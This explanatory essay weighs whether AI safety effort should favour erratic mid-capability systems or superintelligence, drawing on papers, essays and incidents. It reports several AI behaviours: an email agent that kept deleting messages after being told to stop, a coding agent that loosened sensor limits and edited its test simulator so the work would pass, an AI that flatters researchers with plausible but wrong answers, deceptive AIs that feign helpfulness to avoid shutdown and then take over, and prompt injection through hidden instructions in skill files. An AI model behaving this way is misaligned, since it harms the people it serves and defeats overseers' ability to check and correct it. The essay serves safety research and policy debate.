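# Should AI safety work put incoherent mid-capability systems ahead of superintelligence?

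## What is being compared

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Its money, people and political attention are limited, so foundations have to choose which grants to fund, researchers which problems to work on for the next few years, and legislators which bills to push. Those choices depend on how people think AI would go badly wrong, and two views of this favor different work.

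One of the risks being compared is a disaster that nobody intends. For example, an operator hands a nuclear power station to an AI agent, a system that uses tools to take a series of actions. The agent runs the station well for months, but one night it loses track of its task and the reactor melts down. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same example, with an agent that gets distracted reading French poetry. Smaller cases have already happened. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay on how badly institutions may handle advanced AI ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), describes one at Meta. The director of alignment at the company's superintelligence laboratory connected an agent to her email. The agent began deleting her messages and kept going when she tried to stop it, so she had to run to her computer and shut it down by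 hand.

In the other disaster, the AI system follows a plan. A company trains a system far more capable than its staff, but the system's goal differs slightly from the one the company intended. The system behaves helpfully for years to avoid being switched off, while gathering computers, money and allies. Once it no longer needs its makers, it turns against them. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who thinks this outcome unlikely, lays out the usual argument for it in four steps. First, developers build machines as intelligent as the smartest people. Second, the developers or the machines themselves build something much more intelligent than any person or institution. Third, this new system is extremely effective at pursuing whatever goal it has. Fourth, if that goal is even slightly off, overthrowing civilization becomes a useful intermediate step, as it would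 be for a system told to make as many paperclips as possible.

Writers usually associate blunders with AI of middling general ability and harmful plans with superintelligence. But a superintelligence could also blunder, and a weaker system could scheme, which means deliberately deceiving its overseers to pursue hidden aims.

### Four properties

People who worry about the blunder tend to describe the systems involved as jagged, short-sighted, incoherent and at odds with one another, often mentioning several of these properties together. A system can have any one of them without the rest.

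A *jagged* system is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A chess engine is the extreme case. It beats every human at chess and can do nothing else, yet it pursues the same goal in every game and will give up a piece now for a win many moves later. Performance can also be uneven within a single task. A language model may answer one question correctly and then confidently give a false answer to a similar-looking one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this pattern as the main obstacle to using such models well. Average scores hide the unevenness. In the experiments of *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, small neural networks learned to predict sequences so well that their error on ordinary inputs was less than a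 thirtieth of the margin allowed, but they misplaced as much as a quarter of the probability on sequences constructed to probe them.

A *myopic* system gives little or no weight to consequences beyond a short horizon. One example would be an AI office manager that matches a competent person at every part of the job but always picks whatever makes this week's figures look best. Such a manager would be myopic without being uneven or erratic.

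Myopia rules out long plans, but it also removes a reason to delay harming people, because a myopic system doesn't care about its own future. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post from the research group AI Impacts ("TAI" is transformative AI), points out that AI systems depend on an electricity grid that people run and on specialized chips that last five to seven years. Replacing those chips takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. An AI that cared about its own future would therefore have reason to test whether it could do all this itself before harming the people who do it now. AI Impacts describes acting sooner as gambling on untested skills.

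*Incoherent* is the hardest of the four words to define. A coherent system acts toward the same ends across time, situations and copies of itself, and an incoherent one doesn't. Sohl-Dickstein's favourite example is people, who pursue shifting and inconsistent goals and constantly sabotage themselves. Someone can save for retirement for thirty years and smoke the whole time. That person isn't myopic, because they plan decades ahead, and isn't jagged, because jaggedness is measured against human ability. Among AI systems, Hägele and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time it was asked the same question about its own disconnection. They measure inconsistency as error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that comes from differences between attempts, not how often the model errs.

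When Sohl-Dickstein asked volunteers to rank animals, people, organizations and AI models by coherence, the instructions described coherence in three ways, including whether a single fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermines itself. A commenter under the critique *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* objects that this conflates at least two notions. The objection seems right, because a charity with two unrelated missions may serve both well without undermining either. An incoherent system can still be capable. Sohl-Dickstein suggests treating effective capability as roughly the total capability multiplied by the fraction that the system applies coherently, so a system with ten times the ability and half the coherence would get five times as much done.

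Finally, *uncoordinated* describes a group of systems whose actions conflict, though each may work fine alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give a small demonstration in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. An American driver and an Indian driver could block an ambulance in the same way without either being jagged, myopic or incoherent.

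The drivers wanted the same thing. Hammond and colleagues call that kind of failure miscoordination and expect it to ease as AI systems get better at communicating. When the agents' goals differ, they call it conflict, and they think more capable systems could make it worse. So poor coordination isn't limited to mid-capability systems.

Tests of real models often measure more than one property. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8 percent. This combined score penalizes jaggedness (always failing on the same variant) and incoherence (failing on a different try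 each time) equally, although the remedies may well differ.

### Mid-capability and superintelligence

It takes much less to destroy an industrial economy than to keep one going, and mid-capability AI lives in that gap.

An AI system may need only one skill to be destructive. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of a malicious expert who wants a new bioweapon and needs only a model with strong biological abilities. The article predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. Turchin and Denkenberger made a similar point in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, before large language models became dominant in the field. They imagined a computer virus with no general intelligence but superhuman skill at finding software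 flaws or writing deceptive emails.

Sustaining an economy requires nearly every capability. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, described this requirement in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in early 2026 and called it self-sufficient AI. She meant a population of AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair power plants, mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to hold them. It would also have to cope with unforeseen shortages and accidents.

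Estimates differ on how many people such an economy would still need. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could get by with only thousands of human helpers before needing none. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the number is closer to tens of millions, because so many small jobs need a person on site, for example at a mine in Chile that supplies a resource.

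Mid-capability AI can do serious damage in some domains but can't run an economy without people or reliably outplan humanity. The definition includes planning because an AI could take control without being self-sufficient. Planned Obsolescence allows that AI systems might take over the world and hold it while still depending on people for key physical work. Lee can imagine, in theory, a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. An AI that could bring that about against human resistance would not count as mid-capability, even if it still needed people for physical work. Self-sufficiency also depends on how widely people have deployed the systems, not only on how capable they are. For example, people might still run all of a country's power stations even though an AI could do it.

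Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy and research. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it in nearly the same way, as systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement is a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A very large number of AI systems, each only about as able as a person, might fit neither category. None would be superintelligent individually, but if together they could reliably outplan humanity, they would not count as mid-capability either. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that a large set of AIs would be worth worrying about even if they had no bodies and acted through the internet.

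"Mid-capability" describes a system's general competence, and such a system can still excel at particular tasks. Models of late 2026 already surpass people in parts of mathematics. In the introduction to a paper about models that miscount coffee mugs, Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also mention a reported formalization, in the proof checker Lean, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on the prime numbers.

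### What a claim of priority has to weigh

Suppose someone argues that one of the two dangers should come first. The argument has to cover at least four grounds.

*Likelihood* is the chance that the disaster happens if nobody does anything more to prevent it. Sohl-Dickstein considers an accidental takeover by a misaligned superintelligence about as likely as any other specific forecast that rests on a chain of untested assumptions. The same reason for doubt applies to detailed forecasts about weaker systems. Likelihood is also easy to confuse with timing. The first disaster to happen need not be the most likely or the worst.

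*Severity* is how bad the disaster would be. The main distinction is between disasters that humanity recovers from and irrecoverable ones, after which it dies out or never regains control of its future. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, gives the example of a pathogen that kills 99.99 percent of people. More than 800,000 would survive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. How much worse extinction would be than such a catastrophe depends on how much one values the generations that would otherwise have followed.

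*Tractability* is how much of the risk a given amount of effort removes. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* predicts that closer study of low-competence failures would turn up cheap interventions, though it doesn't name any. Money is poorly spent on a danger that no known work would reduce, even a severe and likely one, except perhaps to look for work that would.

*Neglectedness* is how little work other people are already doing on a problem. It matters because the first researchers on a problem usually take the easiest gains, so one more person adds less in a crowded field than in an empty one. Claims of neglect are common in this literature. The same essay argues that the AI safety community underinvests in low-competence failures, Turchin and Denkenberger call the risks of early AI underexplored, and Hammond and colleagues say much the same of risks from many interacting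 agents. Each of these works argues for its own subject, and the essay gives no count of researchers or funding.

The four grounds work roughly like factors in a product, so a very low value on one can undo high values on the others.

"Prioritize" also has two meanings, and much of the apparent disagreement may come from speakers using different ones. It can refer to the next unit of effort, such as the next grant or hire, or to the bulk of all effort. In a field with ninety people working on superintelligence and ten on mid-capability systems, someone can think that the next five should join the ten and still think that most of the field is where it should be. Moving forty people across would need a much stronger argument. Several authors who want more attention for clumsy failures make only the more modest claim, about the next unit of effort. Transformer says that none of its argument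 is a reason to stop worrying about general AI, Sohl-Dickstein asks readers not to take the 2023 post as a case against alignment work, and *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* ends by affirming that the threat from superintelligence is real.

### The work at stake

Superintelligence-focused alignment is research on making the aims of a superintelligent system safe before anyone builds it. Prioritising mid-capability systems would favour three other kinds of work. Robustness research is work on keeping systems behaving as intended when inputs are unusual or hostile. Restrictions on narrow dangerous capabilities are meant to keep skills such as hacking or pathogen design out of models, or away from people who would misuse them. Limits on autonomy set how much an agent may do before a person must approve or can intervene.

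Research on reward hacking doesn't fit neatly into either category. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on the training or test measure without doing what its developers intended. Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on it becomes relatively more important if capable AI tends to be erratic. But a system that has learned to pursue the measure instead of the purpose also has a slightly wrong goal, and the scenario in which a superintelligence carries out a long plan starts with such a goal.

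## The case for putting mid-capability systems first

People who would move effort toward robustness, restrictions and limits on autonomy give at least five arguments for doing so. These arguments rest on different premises, and some of the people who make them disagree about how companies and governments behave.

### Mid-capability systems will arrive first

If AI keeps improving, it will probably be able to do serious damage some time before it can outplan humanity. Transformer's prediction about the first society-wide risks assumes this order. So does Ihor Kendiukhov, who wrote *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*. In a comment under that essay, Kendiukhov expects people to fail at fairly easy institutional problems before they face the hard technical ones.

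The earlier danger doesn't deserve more weight just because people must survive it to reach the later one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mid-capability AI has a 5 percent chance of causing an irrecoverable disaster, and that superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of causing one in a world that gets that far. The chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 percent, and would be the same if the two risks came in the opposite order. Cutting the early risk to 4 percent raises that chance to 76.8 percent. Cutting the later risk to 19 percent raises it to 76.95 percent, slightly more, because some of the worlds saved from the first disaster go on to suffer the second. If the two risks swapped sizes, cutting the early one by a point would help more.

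The order in which the dangers arrive affects how soon work on each must start. Work on a danger two years away can't wait, but work on one ten years away can, unless it will take ten years. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) lists problems that people wish their predecessors had started on decades earlier, including antibiotic resistance and the housing shortage in major cities. The group grants that distant risks are harder to foresee and that early preparations may fail, but it still thinks some basic steps are worth taking.

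An early disaster could also change whether the later danger arrives. A commenter under Kendiukhov's essay thinks that AI which can't rapidly improve itself is much less likely to kill everyone, but could still cause many kinds of disaster that disrupt chip factories or research labs and leave survivors. In the commenter's example, bots are good at hacking but bad at maintaining secure code, so the internet fills with scams and viruses, people go back to paper, and factories mostly stop making chips. Another commenter hopes that a severe near-miss would make organizations more careful. Neither is a reason to welcome a disaster, but both weaken the assumption that early failures simply add to the later danger.

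### Weak defenders lower the bar

Kendiukhov's main argument is about the people who would have to stop a dangerous AI. The essay collects examples of carelessness in the AI industry. At OpenAI, for instance, a programming error reversed the sign of a model's reward during training. Human raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the error pushed the model toward the most explicit text possible. The team was asleep during the training run and noticed only after it had finished.

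Kendiukhov thinks well-known takeover stories, such as *AI 2027*, give the AI great skill because they assume that its opponents are at least somewhat functional. These stories are about whether a sufficiently intelligent AI could beat a reasonably competent civilization. Kendiukhov wants more work on whether a moderately intelligent AI could do catastrophic harm to a civilization that responds badly to new technology.

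The alignment researcher John Wentworth described two routes to disaster, scheming and slop. Slop is AI output that looks sound at first glance but isn't. For example, people might ask an early AI how to make a stronger one safe, accept a plausible but wrong answer, and build the stronger one. Kendiukhov adds a "third channel", in which AIs defeat humanity even though a competent civilization would catch and contain them. These AIs are slightly above human level in the relevant fields and can do new scientific work, but they can't rapidly improve themselves or gain a decisive advantage.

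In Kendiukhov's main illustration, incoherent mid-capability AIs work with human sympathizers on a supervirus. The research is slow, requires many experiments, and appears in part on public blogs and forums. The people worried about it have no institutional power, and those with power are busy, think the concern is overblown, or are helping with the research.

The essay lists other scenarios more briefly:

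- A political appointee orders a lab to turn off its safety filtering because it hurts industrial competitiveness.
- A company leaves out an alignment technique because it would raise costs by 2 percent.
- A lab's technical secrets leak to groups with no safety culture.
- Institutions ignore or play down early warnings, even deaths.
- Wealthy people openly help a visibly misaligned AI because they prefer its goals or expect to profit. Kendiukhov thinks this is far more likely than an AI having to recruit helpers in secret.
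- Labs count indefinitely on scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise stronger AI.

Kendiukhov also thinks we should worry about superintelligence, and predicts that the threats from it "are going to kill us if we survive until then".

The AIs in the third channel pursue bad goals steadily, so they are coherent, though fairly weak. They are quite different from an agent that loses track of its task in a power station.

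AI Minor News' *Are AI Agents Leading Us to a 'Foolish Apocalypse'?* (2026) summarizes a post by the software developer Matthew Honnibal, who warns of a "clownpocalypse", a security catastrophe built from avoidable mistakes. Once agents can develop attack tools by themselves, an attack may cost less than it earns. Users also install "skills", text files that tell an agent how to do a job. Jamieson O'Reilly showed how to control agents by hiding instructions in a part of such a file that the agent reads but people don't normally see. The vulnerability then stayed open for weeks. OpenClaw spread quickly despite leaked keys and configuration errors. Krebs on Security (2026) names it as the agent that deleted the Meta director's messages.

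A disaster might happen without an attacker if people trust a helpful system with a job it can't do, such as telling real missile launches from false alarms. The system's goals would already be fine, so improving them wouldn't fix it.

One weakness in all these versions is that a careless civilization would be careless about superintelligence too. Another commenter under Kendiukhov's essay describes the wider dispute over alignment as one in which optimists name an approach that could work and pessimists doubt that organizations will be competent enough to use it. Incompetence therefore raises both risks, but it affects mid-capability AI in particular by lowering the level of skill at which an AI becomes dangerous, so the danger comes sooner.

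Others who want less focus on superintelligence reject Kendiukhov's premise. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organizations test a system on low-stakes tasks before trusting it with high-stakes ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws, they say, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and succeeded commercially, while Cruise lost its license and fell behind.

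The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites the chatbot Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, went offline briefly and then returned to millions of users. It also notes that a hospital adopts a prediction tool only after long meetings, an official decision and staff training, while many doctors already ask ChatGPT about treatment on their own.

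A single careless organization can be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the risk of one depends more on the worst adopters than on the typical one. This favors Kendiukhov's position, though Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about the typical hospital or car company.

### Researchers can study these failures now

Today's systems go wrong in ways that people can record, explain and try to fix. If the fixes carry over to somewhat stronger systems, a year of work on today's systems should remove more risk than a year of work on superintelligence, which nobody has built.

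Narayanan and Kapoor give a good example of what such study can reveal. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so the tool had partly been predicting a diagnosis that someone had already made.

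Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers still know very little about how attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database helps, but it takes its cases from news reports, so it reflects what journalists choose to cover. They therefore want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in itself. They regard even deceptive AI as an engineering problem, since defenders can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception.

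The AI Futures Project doubts that these lessons will carry over. The group cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password protects against everyone except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, against which no defense works. Spy agencies have good computer security but still worry about whether their staff are loyal. The group argues that outside controls may contain a system of roughly human ability, but that with a superintelligence, people would need to know that it wasn't working against them.

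Much of the argument survives the reply. The AI Futures Project agrees that controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, partly because they buy time. The case for learning from present failures is therefore strong for mid-capability systems. It is a much weaker reason to stop working on superintelligence, because a method can pass every available test and still fail on a system that understands the tests. The two camps also overlap on this point, since many people who work on superintelligence also experiment on today's models.

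### Harm doesn't need generality

Transformer's bioweapon example and Turchin and Denkenberger's computer virus both rest on the idea that one strong skill can be enough to make an AI dangerous. The AI doesn't need its own plans or goals, because a malicious person can supply them.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because firms have to reorganize around it. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for firms to reorganize.

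Kapoor and Narayanan don't think a superhuman skill necessarily makes the world more dangerous. Programs called fuzzers, which bombard software with unusual inputs to find flaws, have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that during the earlier adjustment to internet attacks, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

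It is unclear how far the comparison with fuzzers extends. A software company can patch millions of machines in a day, but nobody can vaccinate a population that quickly. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan instead argue that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical know-how, and that governments can restrict access to all three. Whether a narrow attack could be irrecoverable is a separate question.

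### Superintelligence may be distant or ill-defined

Narayanan and Kapoor are the main defenders of this argument. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products, and both from the slow process by which organizations learn to use them. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

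The view that AI is a normal technology doesn't depend on AI research slowing down. On this view, AI's economic effects would stay gradual even if its methods improved arbitrarily fast. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that readers who moved toward the view because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it.

They also object to the concept of superintelligence. In their view, nobody can place different species or machines on a single scale of intelligence. They argue that power matters instead, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. People get most of their power from tools, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people who also have AI. In 2025 they predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

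The AI Futures Project responds by citing a joke paper from 2017 that uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. It is unclear whether a long thin snake is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet obviously is. The group also sees no reason why forecasting ability should stop at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the limit, but researchers later found forecasters who beat them.

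The complaint about a single scale doesn't seem to apply, because calling an AI superintelligent only requires comparing it with the best people on each task. The point about people with AI tools is better, but it assumes that the AI helping them is trustworthy, and the dispute is about whether people could trust a very capable AI.

It is harder to settle how far away superintelligence is. The AI Futures Project expected in 2025 that AI would begin to improve itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years. *AI as Normal Technology* gives no date for what comes after the world it describes. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to it, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

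Uncertainty about superintelligence doesn't by itself justify setting it aside. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit Earth or not, and further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would do little to remove the uncertainty.

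The AI Futures Project rejects this distinction. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 percent and a quarter were above 40 percent. Unknown facts, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan, could change those estimates a great deal. The group adds that in early March 2020 some people dismissed a COVID pandemic as too speculative because it required unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China.

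The distinction matters more for research than for the size of the risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if it is. Anyone who accepts those numbers should put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent, whichever kind of uncertainty they reflect. If research could show whether the danger is real, that is a reason to fund it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the numbers, because they think AI forecasts rest on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Their objection to a precise estimate is fair, but it doesn't justify acting as if the risk were zero.

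In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good, or at least no harm, if their own assumptions proved wrong. Their main proposal is resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working, which includes early warning systems, stronger software and protection for whistleblowers. They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, and that concentrating it in a few companies would make any single failure worse.

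In the later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan maintain this position and argue that nonproliferation can provide a delay of a few months at most, because openly available models are so close behind the best ones. But they accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. They also admit that it has been hard to win support for resilience, since it requires many agencies and organizations to work together and the US federal government is not good at that.

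### What each argument would change

The argument from timing affects the order of work more than the division of money. A funder who accepts it would first fund work that can finish soon, such as limits on agents that companies already sell, and could leave funding for slower research on superintelligence unchanged. Legislators would start with rules for current products.

Kendiukhov's third channel calls for different work, because making an AI more reliable doesn't make it safer if its goal is bad. Researchers would need alignment and detection methods cheap enough that companies wouldn't drop them to save 2 percent. Governments would need to make someone responsible for acting on warnings, and to protect labs from political orders to remove safeguards. Honnibal's concern calls for ordinary software security, such as checking skill files and giving agents fewer permissions. To address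 misplaced trust, organizations should test a system on the actual job before handing that job over to it.

People who want to learn from present failures would fund incident reporting, reliability research and legal protection for outside testers. Narayanan and Kapoor include much of this in their list of measures that help however AI turns out, so someone who expects superintelligence soon could support it too.

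People can agree that an AI system can do harm without being general and still disagree about where to put the safeguards. Someone who fears a model that can design pathogens may want developers to remove that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose removing skills that have both good and bad uses, because defenders need them too. For biology, they prefer screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

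Doubt about superintelligence is the most direct reason to move money away from superintelligence-focused alignment, but the money might not go to preventing mid-capability disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, concentrated power and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophes. They would also cautiously encourage companies to release open models, though they concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Kendiukhov counts the leak of a lab's secrets to careless groups among the disasters to prevent, so the two views may support different policies on open releases.

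## The case for keeping superintelligence first

People who want most AI safety work to stay on superintelligence can accept much of the case for prioritizing mid-capability systems. Those systems may well arrive first, careless companies may deploy them, and some may do serious damage. But on this view, most of the risk of an irrecoverable disaster comes from the stronger systems that people build next, and the worst thing a weaker system is likely to do is leave people unprepared for those.

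### Slop in place of a solution

*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) describes how that could happen. Its main claim is about which stage of AI is most dangerous, though it also criticizes research on stopping AI systems from deliberately subverting their developers.

Wentworth starts with a simplified model in which early transformative AI has roughly human ability and superintelligence comes later. The superintelligence will probably kill people or permanently disempower them unless someone solves some hard technical problems before anyone builds it. Nobody knows how to solve these problems, so many researchers hope that early AI will solve them.

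In the disaster that Wentworth considers typical, a lab builds an AI that can greatly speed up research. Its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces slop. The team can't test the answer, because that would mean building a superintelligence and risking death. The researchers are also bad at spotting a wrong answer, because they have only worked on much weaker systems. The lab decides that it has solved the problem and lets the AI improve itself. If anyone notices the mistake, they notice it too late.

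Wentworth adds several variations:

- The AI flatters the researchers with clever arguments for ideas they already liked.
- The researchers ask the AI to attack its own proposal or prove that it works. Its arguments convince them but contain a fatal gap, because persuading a few particular people is much easier than solving the problem.
- The team finds a real solution, but a large organization puts a simplified version into practice, and that version doesn't work.
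- Someone checks whether the AI is scheming and correctly finds that it isn't. The answer is still wrong.

Wentworth often hears researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 to 20 percent because that is how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully. Wentworth finds that range sensible for scheming but thinks most of the risk lies elsewhere. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, thinks scheming deserves more weight than Wentworth gives it.

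The story gives a reason to work directly on the hard problem of aligning superintelligence, even though it begins with an unreliable system of about human ability. Making such systems more reliable in general might not help much, because people may never notice an error in a theory about a machine that nobody has built, whereas they soon notice when an agent deletes their email. Catching the error in the theory requires people who understand the alignment of superintelligence well enough to recognize a bad answer.

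### Why today's methods may not carry over

Wentworth doubts that most current methods would survive even fairly small changes in how AI works. If this doubt is right, it weakens the argument that work on present systems teaches lessons that will also apply to superintelligence.

Developers can look for trouble by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This method could fail if AI becomes far more capable by writing vastly more of this text, until the text resembles the records of a whole simulated society. No person could read it all, and spot checks would reveal little because each passage would depend so much on its context. Some members of the society would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned, and what they say might have little to do with what the system does.

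There may be many generations of AI between the first powerful systems and superintelligence. Wentworth thinks this makes the problem harder, because each generation has to help solve alignment for the next one as well as avoid killing anyone itself. For illustration, if there were five handovers and each independently had a 90 percent chance of going well, the chance of all five going well would be 59 percent. That chance would be higher if later generations caught their predecessors' mistakes.

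### Only one try

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, also puts superintelligence first. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that if superhuman AI is built, people will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

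MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives reasons to expect AI to pass through the human level quickly. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Human brains couldn't easily grow larger during evolution, because a wider birth canal makes walking harder. But a company can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. An AI that improves itself would also get better at making further improvements.

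MIRI expects weak AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", so it agrees that AI will be jagged for a while, but it doesn't expect that stage to last long. Go is a favorable example for this view, but progress in chess was slower. Chess programs were already playing in human tournaments in the 1960s, and a computer didn't beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

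The essay *A central AI alignment problem* predicts that alignment could fail through a "sharp left turn". In this scenario, AI at some point starts to work well in areas far outside its training, including ones that let it reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't, but the training that made it behave well doesn't carry over to those areas.

One argument for keeping superintelligence first is that humanity gets only one try at making it safe. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". When a rocket explodes, engineers can usually find the faulty part and build a better rocket, but if an AI kills everyone, nobody is left to correct the mistake. Researchers can study weak AIs safely because those AIs can't take over, so the first AI that can will differ in a crucial way from all the others. *AGI Ruin* also rejects working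 only on "safe weak problems", because someone will still face the dangerous one.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment has to be perfect. On the book's website, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* accepts that someone who really understood what they were doing could build an AI with some tolerance for error. But an AI could behave well 95 percent of the time today, for many different reasons, and still end up killing everyone. For example, it might be polite to customers because politeness earned high scores in training, and people couldn't infer from its politeness what it would do if it had enough power to ignore them.

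### How risk grows with capability

These arguments are mostly about superintelligence itself. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* looks at the path to it and gives three broad reasons to expect misalignment risk to rise along the way.

More capable AIs are more likely to have seriously bad goals that their developers fail to notice. This is partly because they can do more reasoning that developers can't read, and partly because developers may train them more on long tasks, which Redwood thinks makes misalignment more likely.

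Companies will also give more capable AIs more to do. People now check most of the work that matters, but it will become profitable to run huge numbers of agents with wide permissions and no one watching. Finally, a more capable AI is more likely to succeed if it tries to sabotage safety research, escape, or take over the world.

Redwood Research gives rough estimates, which it calls very uncertain, of the risk from AI at a company that makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment. An AI that triples the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5 percent for an AI that makes research ten times as fast, and to 25 percent, a hundred times the first figure, for one just able to do all AI research without people.

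If these estimates are even roughly right, they support concentrating on later systems. But the 25 percent figure is for an AI that has only just made human researchers unnecessary, which may be some way short of superintelligence, so work aimed only at a vastly superhuman system could miss much of this risk. Giving AI more permissions would also increase accidents, because an agent that loses track of its task can do more damage when it controls more machines.

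### Two mathematical models

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an AI with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. They claim that catastrophe comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence".

In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because a sensor triggers a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the limits on the sensors. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Together, these changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would do little harm, because it couldn't write a change that the engineers would accept.

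Engineers could fix that loophole once they found it. The main theorem is about how much a designer would have to say in advance to rule out every loophole. In simplified form:

information needed ≥ (1 / p) × D(s, q)

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable outcome, where an "outcome" is a complete, detailed history. The safety threshold s is the value below which the result counts as a catastrophe. q is roughly the value people could expect from an AI pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus an allowance for variation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ.

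The designer has to supply more information when good outcomes are rare, because they have to be picked out from many bad ones. The designer also has to supply more when any particular outcome is hard to reach, because the description then has to include many alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of them.

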